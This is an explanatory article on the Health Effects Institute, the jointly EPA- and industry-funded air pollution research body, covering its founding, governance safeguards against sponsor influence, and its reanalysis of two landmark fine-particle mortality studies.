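# Research bodies funded jointly by government and industry: the Health Effects Institute and its counterparts

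## Why did government and car makers set up a research institute together?

The Health Effects Institute is a non-profit organisation in Boston that studies how air pollution affects health. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) provides half of its core funding (money for its general programme rather than for a single project), according to EPA's *Grantee Research Project Results*. Makers of vehicles and engines provide the other half. The agency and the industry chartered the institute together in 1980, and the arrangement has lasted. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) lists a grant of $25 million for 2015 to 2020.

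The institute is the best-known example of an arm's-length body. Interested parties, called sponsors, pay for such an organisation but do not control its decisions on studies and findings.

Such bodies exist because a regulator and the industry it regulates tend to distrust each other's science. When an agency wants to limit a pollutant and a company opposes the limit, each needs evidence for its position and can hire scientists to look for it. But the company suspects the agency of looking for reasons to regulate, the agency suspects the company of looking for reasons not to, and a study from either side mostly persuades the people who paid for it. Researchers call the tendency of studies to favour their funders' interests the "funding effect".

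### The quarrel over exhaust

EPA and the car makers fought through the 1970s over how clean cars had to be, and much of the fight was about health studies. According to Smithsonian Magazine, some of the early evidence came from laboratories where volunteers with asthma or heart disease breathed ozone or carbon monoxide. The dispute over lead in petrol reached a federal appeals court, which had to decide how certain EPA must be of a danger before it may act on lead from car exhaust (opinion available on Justia). Daniel Greenbaum, who became the institute's president in 1994, described the research of the period as "dueling, defensive science" that did not advance understanding (Greenbaum 2022, *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*).

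The government and the car makers had reason to be suspicious of each other. In 1953 the car makers agreed to research pollution jointly, and the US Justice Department later sued them, alleging that they had held back pollution controls they already knew how to build. The Pop History Dig, a popular-history site, notes that the companies vigorously denied this.

EPA's own health research was also in trouble. Critics across the country attacked CHESS, the agency's large programme for linking air pollution to illness in selected communities. John Finklea, who led the epidemiology, was accused of distorting and over-interpreting data, and the affair ended in a House hearing. *Engineering the Environment* (Lee 2013), a history of EPA's first decade, describes the controversy and reports a comparison Finklea made at a conference in April 1974. The federal budget for all air pollution research was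 $54 million, while the three big car makers were spending $700 million on research into emission controls. The two sums are not directly comparable, since much of the companies' money presumably went into engineering rather than health. Finklea's complaint was mainly about access to information that companies treated as proprietary, which he wanted them to release.

The argument that influenced the 1977 law was about the catalytic converter, which breaks down carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel in a car's exhaust. EPA researchers in North Carolina warned that converters also produced sulfuric acid. EPA's engineers in Ann Arbor, Michigan, who tested vehicles and favoured the converter, thought the worry was exaggerated. In March 1975 the EPA Administrator, Russell Train, suspended the stricter 1977 emission standards for a year. The acid was a critical factor in his decision.

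Then General Motors suggested a road test at its own proving ground and ran it with EPA researchers. In April 1976 the researchers reported less acid than they had expected. The episode was minor, but a regulator and a car maker had answered a disputed factual question by doing the experiment together.

### The duty that Congress created in 1977

The scare had mostly faded by August 1977, when Congress amended the Clean Air Act, but the amendments included a general rule about risks from emission controls. Under section 202(a)(4), as it now appears in the U.S. Code, no maker may meet the emission standards by using a control device, system or "element of design" that will cause or contribute to an unreasonable risk to public health, welfare or safety. The rule covers vehicles and engines made after model year 1978. To decide whether a risk is unreasonable, the Administrator must consider,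 among other things, whether the device raises or lowers emissions of pollutants that no standard yet covers, what methods exist for reducing the risk, and whether another device would meet the standards without that risk.

Section 206(a)(3), which the same amendments added, puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. A manufacturer needs an EPA certificate before it can sell a new model, and EPA may issue one only if the manufacturer has established "to the satisfaction of the Administrator" that its devices comply with section 202(a)(4). EPA may order the manufacturer to run tests, and must require it to report promptly any unregulated pollutant that a device adds to the exhaust.

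As written, this duty covers only the parts and design choices that a maker uses to meet emission standards, and it allows some risk as long as the risk is reasonable. People who tell the institute's history often describe it more broadly, as an obligation to prove that cars do not threaten public health. I doubt the narrower wording reassured Detroit's car makers much.

 A maker still had to show that something was absent, and had to show it to an official with every reason to be sceptical.

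Evidence of that kind takes animal experiments and long studies of people. The company paying for them would have needed a favourable result to get its certificate and sell the car, so EPA would have discounted whatever it found. The Justice Department's allegations about the 1953 pact were also less than a decade old. Terry Keating, an EPA official, gives the fullest account of the founding in a workshop report by Guston, Clark and colleagues, *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (2000). In Keating's judgement, the duty put a heavy burden on the industry and did little to ease EPA's distrust of the industry's research.

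The companies had a similar problem, since they could pay for years of studies and still fail to satisfy the Administrator. They also could not comfortably pool the work among themselves, because a research pact between car makers without the government would have resembled their 1953 arrangement.

### Powers, Walsh and the company heads

Keating credits Charles Powers and Michael Walsh with finding a solution. Powers was vice president and chief environmental officer of Cummins, a maker of diesel engines. He was an ethicist who had taught philosophy at Yale, and he later set up another industry-funded institute on toxic chemicals (Phillips, in *Ex-EPA Official Heads New Institute On Health Risks*). Walsh was the deputy assistant administrator in charge of EPA's office for mobile sources, which covers cars and trucks. They proposed an independent institution that would give public and private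 decision-makers the best available information on the health effects of vehicle pollution, and they took the idea to the heads of the major car companies.

Greenbaum dates the talks between the company heads and the EPA Administrator, by then Douglas Costle, to 1978 and 1979. In *Producing Credible Science for Decisions*, Greenbaum (2012) told a House subcommittee that the aim was health science that all parties could agree to.

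*Science (and Engineering!) in Action* (Wall, 2023) gives a slightly different version, told at Cummins, which credits Henry Schacht, the company's chief executive, whose motto was "Facts are friendly!" In this version, Schacht wanted trusted data on diesel exhaust and proposed an independent agency funded half by government and half by industry. The accounts are compatible, since Powers worked for Schacht and could hardly have offered the company's support without him. Neither account is disinterested, though. Wall is a retired Cummins executive speaking more than forty years later, and Powers co-wrote the workshop report in which Keating's account appears.

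The companies would get evidence that EPA could not dismiss as their own, and EPA would get evidence that the companies would find awkward to attack, for less than the full cost of the research. In exchange, both accepted a structure of outside committees that kept them from choosing the studies or shaping the findings. The arrangement did not change the legal duty under section 202(a)(4), which is still in force, and the institute does not certify engines.

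Guston and colleagues use the term boundary organisation for a body that answers to both scientists and policymakers and depends on satisfying both. They hypothesise that such a body is stable because it is accountable to opposing authorities, and that it would lose this stability if it cut itself off from them. Their report does not formally test the hypothesis.

### Archibald Cox and the launch

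The announcement came on 12 December 1980, after about two years of negotiation. The Harvard Crimson's *Cox to Direct Auto Emission Study Center* (1980) reported that Archibald Cox, a Harvard law professor, would lead the institute. Cox said its role was to take the necessary research "out of the adversarial contexts" that had kept EPA and the manufacturers from cooperating. Powers, by then the institute's treasurer, said the two sides could stop "shooting at each other".

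Most Americans knew Cox from Watergate. As the special prosecutor investigating the scandal in 1973, he insisted on getting President Nixon's White House tapes, and Nixon ordered him fired. The attorney general resigned rather than carry out the order. The deputy attorney general, William Ruckelshaus, who had been EPA's first Administrator, also refused and left office.

That history mattered because the obvious worry was that the new institute's funders would put pressure on it. Cox had lost a job for refusing to give way to a president, so it was hard to picture him giving way to an EPA official or a car company. In 1980 he also headed Common Cause, a liberal lobbying group, so nobody was likely to think he sided with industry. Business seems to have thought him fair all the same. A press item in the Reagan Library lists him among those who agreed to serve on a panel of private judges for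 corporate disputes, alongside the president of the Business Roundtable, an association of large companies' chief executives. Walsh's own explanation for the choice was that Cox had a legal orientation and could negotiate.

The rest of the board was similarly eminent and included Donald Kennedy, the president of Stanford University, and William Baker, a former head of Bell Laboratories. Keating writes that the board gave the institute "instant credibility", which it needed because in December 1980 it had no studies for anyone to judge. Cox also set a rule, which the institute has kept, that it would oversee and assess research without taking a position on what policy should follow (Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2020* (2020)). He later recommended the institute to the National Academy of Arbitrators as a model for cooperation between government and the people it regulates.

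EPA's planned share of the first budget was smaller than the equal split usually described. The Crimson reported a budget of $3.52 million, of which EPA would pay $1 million, or about 28%. Keating describes equal contributions of about $3 million each, and adds that the total hardly changed in twenty years, largely because the original agreement had no provision for raising it. The shares probably became equal soon after the launch. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a review by Congress's audit office, found that EPA was getting $2 of research for each federal dollar, which is what a half share would produce. GAO counted 24 manufacturers among the funders. Powers had expected all 27 American and 18 foreign makers to take part eventually.

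### What the studies measure

The institute was chartered to study the health effects of motor vehicle emissions. Its best-known disputes centered on a few ideas from epidemiology, the study of disease in populations.

PM2.5, or fine particles, refers to airborne particles less than 2.5 micrometres across, roughly a thirtieth of the width of a human hair. Engines, power stations and fires produce them, and they are small enough to travel deep into the lungs.

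Researchers often use a cohort study to find out whether such particles shorten lives. They enrol a large group of people, estimate each person's exposure, follow the group for years and compare how many fall ill or die at different levels of exposure. They usually report the result as a relative risk, which is the rate of an outcome in a more exposed group divided by the rate in a less exposed group. If 1,200 of every 100,000 people die each year in dirty cities and 1,000 of every 100,000 die in clean ones, the relative risk is 1,200 ÷ 1,000 = 1.2, which means the death rate is 20% higher in the dirty cities.

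A relative risk of 1.2 means many deaths if millions of people breathe the dirty air. It is also small enough that something other than pollution could explain it. If people in the dirty cities smoke more, for example, smoking might account for some or all of the gap. Researchers adjust their figures for such differences, and critics who dislike the results will question those adjustments first.

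A regulator choosing a limit also needs a quantitative risk assessment, which estimates how much disease a given level of exposure causes. In another invented case, 500 of every 10,000 unexposed workers eventually die of lung cancer, and a career spent breathing a fixed concentration of exhaust carries a relative risk of 1.3. The expected number of deaths among 10,000 exposed workers is then 500 × 1.3 = 650, or 150 more than without the exhaust. The calculation is simple, but it depends on knowing how much exhaust the workers in the original study breathed, often decades earlier and with nobody measuring. In the mid-1980s the institute commissioned a book on the obstacles to quantifying the risks of car pollution. Watson (1988) records in *Project History and Organization* that the institute asked the book's authors to concentrate on what information was needed to quantify the risk and how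 to obtain it.

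## How does the Health Effects Institute keep sponsors away from its findings?

According to *About HEI*, the Health Effects Institute mostly pays scientists at universities and other research centres to do research, and seldom does any itself. A board of directors governs the institute. A Research Committee of outside experts chooses and oversees the studies, and a separate group of outside experts, the Review Committee, judges each study after it ends.

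The Health Effects Institute states in *HEI's Research and Review Processes* that sponsors take no part in selecting, overseeing or evaluating the research. The steps a study goes through from first idea to publication mostly support this, though sponsors are involved at more of them than the statement suggests.

### The board and the money

Sponsors have a direct say in who sits on the board. Greenbaum told the House subcommittee in 2012 that both the EPA Administrator and the industry had accepted the directors, and that none was a current employee of a sponsor. In 2022 he explained that the board appoints both committees without asking the sponsors. Terry Keating gives much the same account in the workshop report by Guston and colleagues, though from a sponsor's side, since EPA's *Health Effects Institute (2020-2025)* lists a Terry Keating as project officer for the agency's grant to the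 institute.

The Health Effects Institute keeps employees of sponsors such as Ford and EPA off its board because they would have to consider their careers when a finding was unwelcome to their employer. The rule covers only current employees, so a retired car executive could presumably serve.

Both sides must agree on each director, so either can block a candidate it distrusts, including an ally of the other side. This probably favours eminent people with few enemies and shuts out some outspoken ones who would do the job well. Any influence the sponsors have on the science is indirect, because the directors pick the committees on their own.

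The equal split of core funding guards against dependence on one sponsor. If the car makers paid for nearly everything, the institute would have a reason to please them. With equal shares, the institute would risk losing half its core funding if it favoured one sponsor over the other. The split gives no protection when both sponsors want the same answer.

The Health Effects Institute has become less specific about the balance between government and industry funding. Its website now calls its funding "joint", while an older copy of the page called it "balanced". The new wording does not prove that the shares have changed. In 1993, the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, recommended that the institute relax its insistence on balanced funding.

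### Setting the questions

A cycle of research begins when the Research Committee and the staff ask the sponsors what they need to know. A five-year plan draws on the answers and on suggestions from other government bodies, non-governmental organisations and scientists. The plan for 2020 to 2025 had four themes: whether measures to clean the air improve health, what mixtures of pollutants do, how transport affects health in cities, and air pollution in developing countries. The staff and committees turn such themes into detailed yearly plans. A new five-year plan runs from 2025 to 2030.

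Sponsors have real influence over the plan, and the institute is open about it. Greenbaum listed responding to sponsors' needs among the plan's purposes. The institute has good reason to ask what they need, since even an excellent study is of no use to a regulator if nobody is deciding the question it addresses. A 1993 review by the National Academy of Sciences found the institute's research to be of high quality but short on relevance and timeliness. Keating reports that the review advised the institute to improve its relationship with its sponsors.

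The institute's sponsors can be in close contact with its authors, as they were for the book on car pollution it commissioned in the mid-1980s. Watson records that the authors presented their outlines at a meeting in Dearborn, Michigan, in autumn 1985, where the organisers invited comments from an audience that included the sponsors. Scientists from General Motors, Ford and EPA were later among the peer reviewers of the drafts. The authors remained free to present their own interpretations, but the book was meant to recommend future research, and the sponsors' scientists could argue with those recommendations before they appeared.

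A sponsor that cannot change the institute's findings may still be able to keep a question off its research agenda. The main check on this is the other sponsor. If the car makers would rather avoid a question, EPA can ask for it to be studied, and vice versa. This check fails for questions that would embarrass both, such as whether a test procedure they had agreed on was missing pollution, so someone else would have to raise them.

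In 2001, members of the public had little chance to respond to the institute's research in progress, according to Heierbacher's *Health Effects Institute (United States)* (2010), a case study written that year after interviews with four senior staff. They had to find out about the annual conference and pay to attend, and the institute gave them no contact person for comments. It has since set up an advisory council on community health research, whose members include community organisers, according to its *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025).

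### Choosing the studies

Once the Research Committee has chosen a subject, the Health Effects Institute publishes a request for applications. Its *Funding Opportunities* page lists one for studies of whether measures to cut traffic emissions in the United States work. Under the institute's *Conflict of Interest Policies*, sponsors may comment on a draft request, but they may not apply for the money, review applications or take part in the decision.

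Outside specialists first assess the scientific quality of the applications. The Research Committee then reviews their merit again and considers how the studies would fit together. It sends its recommendations to the board, which makes the final decision but generally defers to the committee on the science. The board mainly checks how the committee reached its choice, including how it handled conflicts of interest.

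Open competition makes it harder to give a study to a scientist whose answer is predictable, but reviewers could still favour their friends. The institute has therefore borrowed rules from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. A reviewer has a conflict if they work at the same institution as a leading applicant, have collaborated with one in the past three years, wrote a letter of support for the application, or stand to gain financially from it. If the institute cannot avoid using such a reviewer, that person leaves the room during the discussion and does not score or vote. If several committee members must leave, the institute brings in consultants to replace the missing expertise.

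### The contract

The Health Effects Institute's *Investigator Commitments* explains that the Research Committee may ask the chosen scientist, called the principal investigator, to change the study plan before receiving a grant. The committee might drop a part that overlaps with another study, or ask a laboratory to use pollution levels closer to those in ordinary outdoor air. More realistic levels can matter a good deal to a regulator, because harm at an extreme dose may be a poor guide to harm on a city street.

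The investigator's institution then signs a contract under which the institute reimburses costs. Contracts usually last one year. The investigator reports on progress after five and ten months, and the ten-month report is also an application for the next year's money. The Research Committee must approve any departure from the original plan. In Keating's view, the contract gives the institute more control over investigators than is usual. Heierbacher found, however, that the institute very rarely used its strongest power, which is to decline to renew a contract.

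EPA has a formal veto at this stage over studies that involve human participants. Federal rules require the agency to approve the ethics paperwork, and the institute will not sign the contract until EPA has confirmed in writing that the study complies. The approval concerns the protection of volunteers, not what the study might find. Still, it lets EPA hold up an individual study, a power that the other sponsors, the car makers, do not have.

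### Checking the work as it goes on

Investigators may not start collecting or analysing data until the institute has approved a quality plan. According to the institute's *Quality Assurance*, the plan sets out how the team will gather, clean and analyse its data in enough detail for an independent researcher to repeat the study. Greenbaum told Congress that the institute insists on a statistical plan drawn up in advance for every major project. Without one, a team could try several methods after seeing the data and keep the one that gives the most striking or convenient result. Teams may amend their plans later, but they must record the changes.

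The institute also hires outside auditors for studies with human subjects and for some others that regulators are likely to use. They usually audit twice, first towards the end of the first year or during the second, when they visit the team, interview its members, watch them work and trace figures back to the raw data. Later they check whether the final report matches the data. When a study relies on administrative records that others have already audited, or that the auditors cannot open, they may examine only the report.

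The published study includes a signed statement that the audit took place, but the auditors' detailed findings are confidential, so readers cannot see which errors the team had to correct.

Members of the Research Committee, staff and other experts may also visit a laboratory to check on a study. Sponsors' employees can join them if they have the most suitable expertise for some part of the study. For example, an engine maker's engineer may well know more than any professor about how a test engine behaves. But such a visit is a form of oversight, so the institute's statement that sponsors have no part in overseeing research is a little too strong.

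Sponsors also hear about work in progress at the annual conference, which all principal investigators are expected to attend. They can question the investigators there and give the institute their opinion of its programme.

### Reporting everything

At the end of a study, the investigator must write a full report. The Research Committee's involvement stops when the report arrives. The contract requires the investigator to include all results, whether or not they fit the hypothesis, according to the Health Effects Institute's *HEI Report Templates and Guidance*.

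This duty is meant to counter publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer studies that found an effect. Suppose a pollutant is harmless and a team tests it against 20 illnesses, counting a result as an effect if chance alone would produce it only 5% of the time. On average, one of the 20 tests will still show an effect (20 × 0.05 = 1). A paper about that illness alone would look like evidence of harm, but the fluke would be much easier to spot in a report on all 20. A company could also make a harmful pollutant look safe by publishing only the tests that found no effect. Both sponsors therefore benefit from the rule, though neither can bury results it dislikes.

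The institute encourages investigators to publish in journals as well. They must send the institute each manuscript when they submit it to a journal. The contract discourages them from announcing results outside the scientific community before peer review.

### A different committee judges the result

The Review Committee takes over when the report comes in. Its members did not choose or supervise the study, so they have no past decision to defend. A Research Committee member who had backed an expensive project for four years might find it hard to admit that it had failed.

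According to Heierbacher, the rules in 2001 also restricted moves between committees. Someone leaving the Review Committee could be considered for the Research Committee immediately, but someone moving the other way had to wait several years. Without the wait, a former Research Committee member might have judged a study that he or she had helped to run. The institute's scientific staff, however, supports both committees.

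The Review Committee sends the report to outside specialists and combines their comments with its own. It questions the methods, data and conclusions, and sometimes asks for new analyses. The Health Effects Institute's *Final Report and Review Process* explains that the investigator may revise the report or dispute the comments, much as with a journal. The committee has rarely refused to publish a report. Those refusals are exceptions to the institute's promise to publish all results, though the investigator could still submit the work to a journal.

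At least two biostatisticians take part in each review. They check whether the team used suitable methods, because a reasonable-looking choice about how to adjust for smoking or income can make a small difference in risk appear or disappear. They also compare any apparent effect with the rest of the results, including those that showed no effect. Having two of them presumably makes it less likely that one person's preferred method will determine the review's conclusion.

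The reviewers can ask for the underlying data and computer code, which the contract entitles the institute to obtain, so they can check how the investigators handled the data rather than take it on trust. Under the Health Effects Institute's *Data Access Policy* (2025), investigators must keep their data for at least five years after publication and give 90 days' notice before destroying any. They must also plan from the outset how other researchers will get access once the report is published.

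Outsiders cannot always get all of a study's data. If a team used records under a confidentiality agreement with a health agency, for example, the investigator will only direct other researchers to that agency. The institute also will not release information that could identify a participant unless the person asking has the necessary approvals. These limits protect patients, but they mean a critic can sometimes complain that nobody outside has checked the numbers.

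While editors prepare the accepted report, the Review Committee writes a Commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses and on how the findings bear on other research and on regulation. The investigator may correct factual mistakes in the Commentary and reply to criticisms, but the committee decides its final content. The institute then publishes the report and the Commentary together, free of charge, with a short statement for non-scientists. If a sponsor quotes the investigator's boldest sentence, an opponent can quote the committee's doubts from the same volume.

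Sponsors have no vote at this stage. Heierbacher writes that the Review Committee briefed the sponsors on studies likely to cause controversy, and the sponsors could ask questions and voice concerns. But only the committee and its consultants could suggest changes between the investigator's draft and publication.

Heierbacher estimated that the review takes up to eight months and found that some investigators had moved on to other work by then and were not fully involved.

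Sponsors can be more involved in the institute's special reports, which mostly survey existing research on a subject or reassess an important study that the institute did not fund. The expert panels that write them follow the same conflict-of-interest rules as the two committees, but people associated with sponsors may serve as outside reviewers if they have unique expertise. This exception matters because a regulator can give more weight to a survey of a whole field than to any single study.

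### Who may sit on a committee

No employee of a sponsor may join the Research Committee or the Review Committee. The annual report lists 11 Research Committee members for 2025, all of whom held posts at universities in the United States, Canada, Britain and Greece.

Prospective members fill in a two-part form, similar to one the US National Academies use for their panels. They list their ties to organisations in the first part and declare conflicts, generally financial ones, in the second, and they update the information from time to time. The board then decides whether it can manage any conflict, for instance by having the member sit out certain discussions. The institute strongly discourages members from seeking its research money during their terms, but does not forbid it.

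Investigators must also disclose their interests. They must name every source that has paid them, or their institution on their behalf, more than $3,000 in the past 36 months. This includes fees for consulting or expert testimony. They must also report relevant patents and investments. An investigator who once took money from a car maker can still win a contract, but readers should be able to find out about the payment.

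In 2012, Greenbaum argued against barring every scientist who has ever taken industry money, and warned Congress not to put the selection of scientists in a "strait jacket". He said some of the best experts have had money from several kinds of sponsor and can still give a balanced view. He would exclude people with a real and current conflict, such as a direct financial interest in the outcome, but not those who had merely received funds from industry or EPA. He would also accept people who work for industry or an environmental group if they have no such conflict, although the institute's own rule is stricter and bans sponsors' employees.

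His argument is strong on practical grounds. Many good scientists already avoid public controversies, as Greenbaum pointed out, so the pool of candidates is limited. A ban on industry money alone would also tilt the committees towards people EPA had funded, and the car makers would notice the imbalance. Extending the ban to EPA's money would exclude many of the people who know the subject.

The weak point is the word "current". A professor with no industry contract today may hope for one next year, and may go easy on a company even with nothing to gain from a particular result. Greenbaum also had a stake in the question, since his institute depended on industry money.

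The institute requires that committee members have not shown a "lack of objectivity" in their field, which could exclude a habitual partisan with no financial conflict. This is only a partial safeguard, because it means judging a person's character as a scientist, which no dollar threshold can settle. The institute accepts that such decisions are matters of judgement, and it relies on members and reviewers to declare their own conflicts.

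### Why it takes no side on policy

In 2022 Greenbaum said the board kept to Cox's rule against policy positions because people might read the institute's later results as support for any position it had taken. If it had called for a tighter limit on soot, for example, a study that found less harm than expected could hurt its reputation. Car makers would then suspect it of protecting that reputation, even if its next study was sound.

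The institute doesn't recommend policies, but it wants its research to inform them. Greenbaum also said that the institute would have failed if nobody used its work to make better decisions, and each Commentary explains what a study means for regulation. Such explanations can come close to recommendations. The 2025 annual report describes a study which found that national tailpipe rules had probably reduced harmful birth outcomes, and adds that the study joins a "large body of evidence in support of such regulations". A car maker fighting those rules could fairly ask whether that sentence reports a finding or takes a side.

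## Did its work settle the dispute over deaths from fine particles?

The institute's hardest test was checking two studies that other researchers had designed and run. Both linked fine particles to early death, and EPA relied on both when it set a limit that industry opposed. The institute's check, published in 2000, largely settled whether the original researchers had handled their data properly. People went on arguing about whether the particles themselves caused the deaths and how clean the air had to be.

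### Two studies and a new limit

For the Harvard Six Cities Study, Douglas Dockery and colleagues followed 8,111 adults in six American communities for 14 to 16 years, starting in the mid-1970s. After adjusting for smoking and other differences between residents, they reported in 1993 that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted community, Steubenville in Ohio, than in the cleanest, Portage in Wisconsin (a relative risk of 1.26). Steubenville's air held 18.6 more micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre (µg/m³) than Portage's.

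Arden Pope and colleagues then used a far larger cohort, which the American Cancer Society had enrolled for other purposes. They followed 552,138 adults in 154 cities from 1982 to 1989 and had fine-particle measurements for 50 of those cities. The relative risk of death was 1.17 for a difference of 24.5 µg/m³, the gap between the cleanest and dirtiest of the 50.

The two results differ more than they appear to, because they are based on different gaps in pollution. For every additional 10 µg/m³ of fine particles, the Six Cities figure works out at roughly 13% more deaths, and the cancer society figure at about 7%.

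The Harvard team picked its participants at random, interviewed them and took its own air measurements, but it had only six cities to compare. The cancer society's study covered many cities, but its volunteers had recruited their own friends and relatives as participants, and its pollution figures came from monitors that EPA had installed for other reasons.

In 1997 EPA set its first limit on PM2.5, an annual average of 15 µg/m³. *Lung Cancer, Cardiopulmonary Mortality, and Long-term Exposure to Fine Particulate Air Pollution* (Pope, Burnett and colleagues, 2002) describes the two cohort studies as the main original basis for the annual limit. Industry groups challenged the limit and a federal appeals court blocked it, but the Supreme Court eventually upheld it.

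The critics had some reasonable doubts. People in the dirty cities might have smoked more than the researchers had allowed for, or exercised less. The pollution measurements also covered only a few years, but someone who died in 1985 might have breathed much dirtier air in the 1950s. Other scientists could test these explanations only if they had the records of individual participants.

### Sharing the data without exposing people

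Companies, members of Congress and other scientists pressed EPA for the records, and EPA in turn pressed Harvard and the cancer society, according to the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000). Some argued that data from federally funded research belonged to the public. But the researchers had promised participants confidentiality, and removing the names would not have been enough to protect it. Anyone who knows a person's town, age, sex and exact date of death can probably identify the person from the local newspaper, especially in a town as small as Portage.

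In April 1997 James Ware, a Harvard dean and one of the Six Cities authors, asked the institute to organise a reanalysis, a fresh check of an existing study using its original data. The cancer society made the same request soon afterwards. The institute had already begun re-checking studies of pollution and daily deaths in 1994, as its *Particulate Air Pollution and Daily Mortality* (1995) records.

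The board appointed nine experts to oversee the work, chaired by Arthur Upton, a former director of the National Cancer Institute. It turned away anyone who had worked on either study, but it did not automatically exclude people who had spoken publicly about the proposed limit. One of the nine, Suresh Moolgavkar, had published criticism of the evidence on particles. A separate advisory board, which commented on the plan and early progress, included members from General Motors, Mobil, EPA, the car workers' union and the American Lung Association. The likely opponents could therefore name the tests they wanted before anyone knew the results.

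Thirteen teams from the United States, Canada and Europe applied to do the analysis. The experts checked the applicants for ties to Harvard or the original investigators, research meant to advance a position on the limit, and authorship of EPA's own scientific review. They chose a Canadian group led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The work took two years and cost $899,046.

In March 1998, all the parties signed an agreement on the data. Krewski's team got complete access to the original records but had to keep them in a dedicated, secure computing facility and return or destroy its copies when the project ended. The institute's reviewers could see the team's data only under confidentiality agreements. The original investigators still owned their data, and nobody else could see it without their written consent. The investigators answered the team's questions and could publish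 comments on the results, but they took no part in the analysis.

The public therefore got a full account of the methods and results, but not the records. Someone who distrusted the team still could not repeat the analysis independently, which became important later.

### What the auditors found

The auditors drew random samples of 250 questionnaires and 250 death certificates from each study and compared them with the computer files. With samples of that size, they could distinguish a 5% error rate, which would produce 12 or 13 errors on average, from a 1% rate, which would produce two or three.

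In the Six Cities sample, 2 of 250 dates of death were wrong, and the auditors would have classified 2 of 250 deaths under a different cause. The job records had more discrepancies. Of the 249 questionnaires the auditors could find, 14 had a discrepancy about exposure to dust at work and 15 about exposure to fumes.

The team also found a programming mistake that had ended the observation period too early for some participants, removing about 1% of the total time under observation. This small loss mattered because it was greatest in Portage and Topeka, two of the cleaner cities, and a mistake that affects clean and dirty cities unequally can create a false difference between them. The team restored the missing time, which added 14 deaths to the analysis, and the result barely changed.

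The cancer society's records were in poorer condition. Staff had destroyed the paper questionnaires after microfilming them, and had lost the follow-up records when the society moved from New York to Atlanta. Programming errors had left out 7,706 women who used to smoke and 5,421 deaths among women, almost a tenth of all the deaths that should have been included. Restoring them raised the estimated risks slightly.

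The auditors could not check the cancer society study's pollution figures because the documentation no longer existed. Krewski's team rebuilt them from EPA databases. With the new figures for the same 50 cities, the relative risk was 1.14, compared with 1.18 using the old ones. The institute called these results essentially the same, which is fair, although the estimated excess risk fell by about a fifth.

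The auditors also could not get a formal protocol for either study, the advance plan that the institute requires from its own investigators. Both studies had flaws that opponents could have used against them, but the auditors found no signs that anyone had manipulated the data to reach a particular result.

Using the original data and methods, the team got relative risks of 1.28 for Six Cities and 1.18 for the cancer society study, very close to the published figures.

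### Trying to make the result go away

Repeating a calculation shows only that the first team did it correctly. Krewski's team spent much of its effort on sensitivity tests, in which it changed the assumptions to see whether the link between particles and deaths disappeared. For some of these tests, the table gives the relative risk of death from any cause in the most polluted cities compared with the least polluted.

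| Analysis | Six Cities | Cancer society |
|---|---|---|
| Original publication | 1.26 | 1.17 |
| Replication | 1.28 | 1.18 |
| No adjustment beyond basics such as age and sex | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| Largest set of personal adjustments | 1.27 | 1.17 |
| People who did not finish high school | 1.45 | 1.35 |
| People who finished high school only | 1.30 | 1.23 |
| People with more than a high school education | 0.97 | 1.06 |

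Adjusting for smoking, weight and similar factors lowered the estimated risk, as the critics had expected, but the original researchers had already done most of this. When Krewski's team added more detail on smoking, marital status, alcohol and other factors, the estimates hardly changed. The team also scored every job from 0 to 6 for dirtiness, in case people in polluted cities did dirtier work. Adjusting for these scores made almost no difference to the results for all deaths, or for deaths from heart and lung disease.

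One new result was that particles seemed to do the most harm to people who had not finished high school, with no clear effect on those who had studied beyond it. Krewski's team was unsure why, but suggested that education might stand in for income and social position. Poorer people may live closer to busy roads or have worse health to begin with. The pattern may also help explain why the two studies gave such different figures, since 59% of the cancer society's participants had gone beyond high school, compared with 34% in Six Cities. If so, the cancer society study probably understated the risk to the population as a whole.

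Two other tests weakened the Six Cities result without removing it. When the team let pollution levels vary from year to year instead of using a single average, the relative risk fell from 1.32 to 1.16. (The starting figure is higher than in the table because this test used a different statistical method.) Among the 18.5% of participants who moved away, the relative risk was only 1.08, though they were too few for a reliable estimate.

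The most awkward finding was that cities with more sulphur dioxide, a gas that comes mainly from burning coal and oil, had higher death rates even after the team adjusted for particles. Adjusting for sulphur dioxide also cut the relative risk for sulphate, a common ingredient of fine particles, from 1.16 to 1.04. The relative risk for fine particles as a whole stayed above 1, but in some models the team could no longer rule out chance.

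The EPA's limit applies to the total weight of fine particles, whatever they consist of. If sulphur dioxide, or something that accompanies it, causes much of the harm, a city could meet the limit by removing harmless dust and save few lives. Krewski's team concluded that more than one part of the pollution mixture may raise death rates, and the institute's reviewers agreed.

The team was also among the first to account properly for geography in such data. Neighbouring cities tend to have similar air and similar death rates, so 50 cities provide less evidence than 50 independent ones would. Allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of particles but did not eliminate it. The reviewers warned in their Commentary that the correction might go too far. Fine particles drift across regions, so a method that removes regional patterns may also remove some of the real effect. The reviewers added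 that no single study of this kind can prove that pollution causes deaths.

Both sides could cite the report, EPA for the replicated risks and industry for the findings on sulphur dioxide. But it became hard to argue that the original researchers had invented the effect or botched the analysis.

Pope and colleagues later extended the follow-up of the cancer society cohort to 1998, which tripled the number of deaths they could analyze, and used some of the pollution data that Krewski's team had compiled for the reanalysis. They estimated that each additional 10 µg/m³ of fine particles raised deaths from all causes by about 4%, from heart and lung disease by 6% and from lung cancer by 8%. Neither the 1995 study nor the reanalysis had found a link between fine particles and lung cancer. Krewski was a co-author, so this was not a second independent check.

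### Deaths from one day to the next

The institute also paid for a different kind of evidence, the National Morbidity, Mortality, and Air Pollution Study. Its researchers, mostly at Johns Hopkins University, compared each day's deaths in a city with that city's pollution on the same day or a few days before. A city's smoking rate changes too little from day to day to distort this comparison much, but weather and season can distort it, since a heatwave may bring both stagnant air and extra deaths.

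A daily study is also a poor measure of how much life people lose. If pollution mainly kills people who would have died within days anyway, it does much less harm to public health than if it shortens lives by years. Cohort studies are better suited to measuring this loss, so the two kinds of evidence complement each other.

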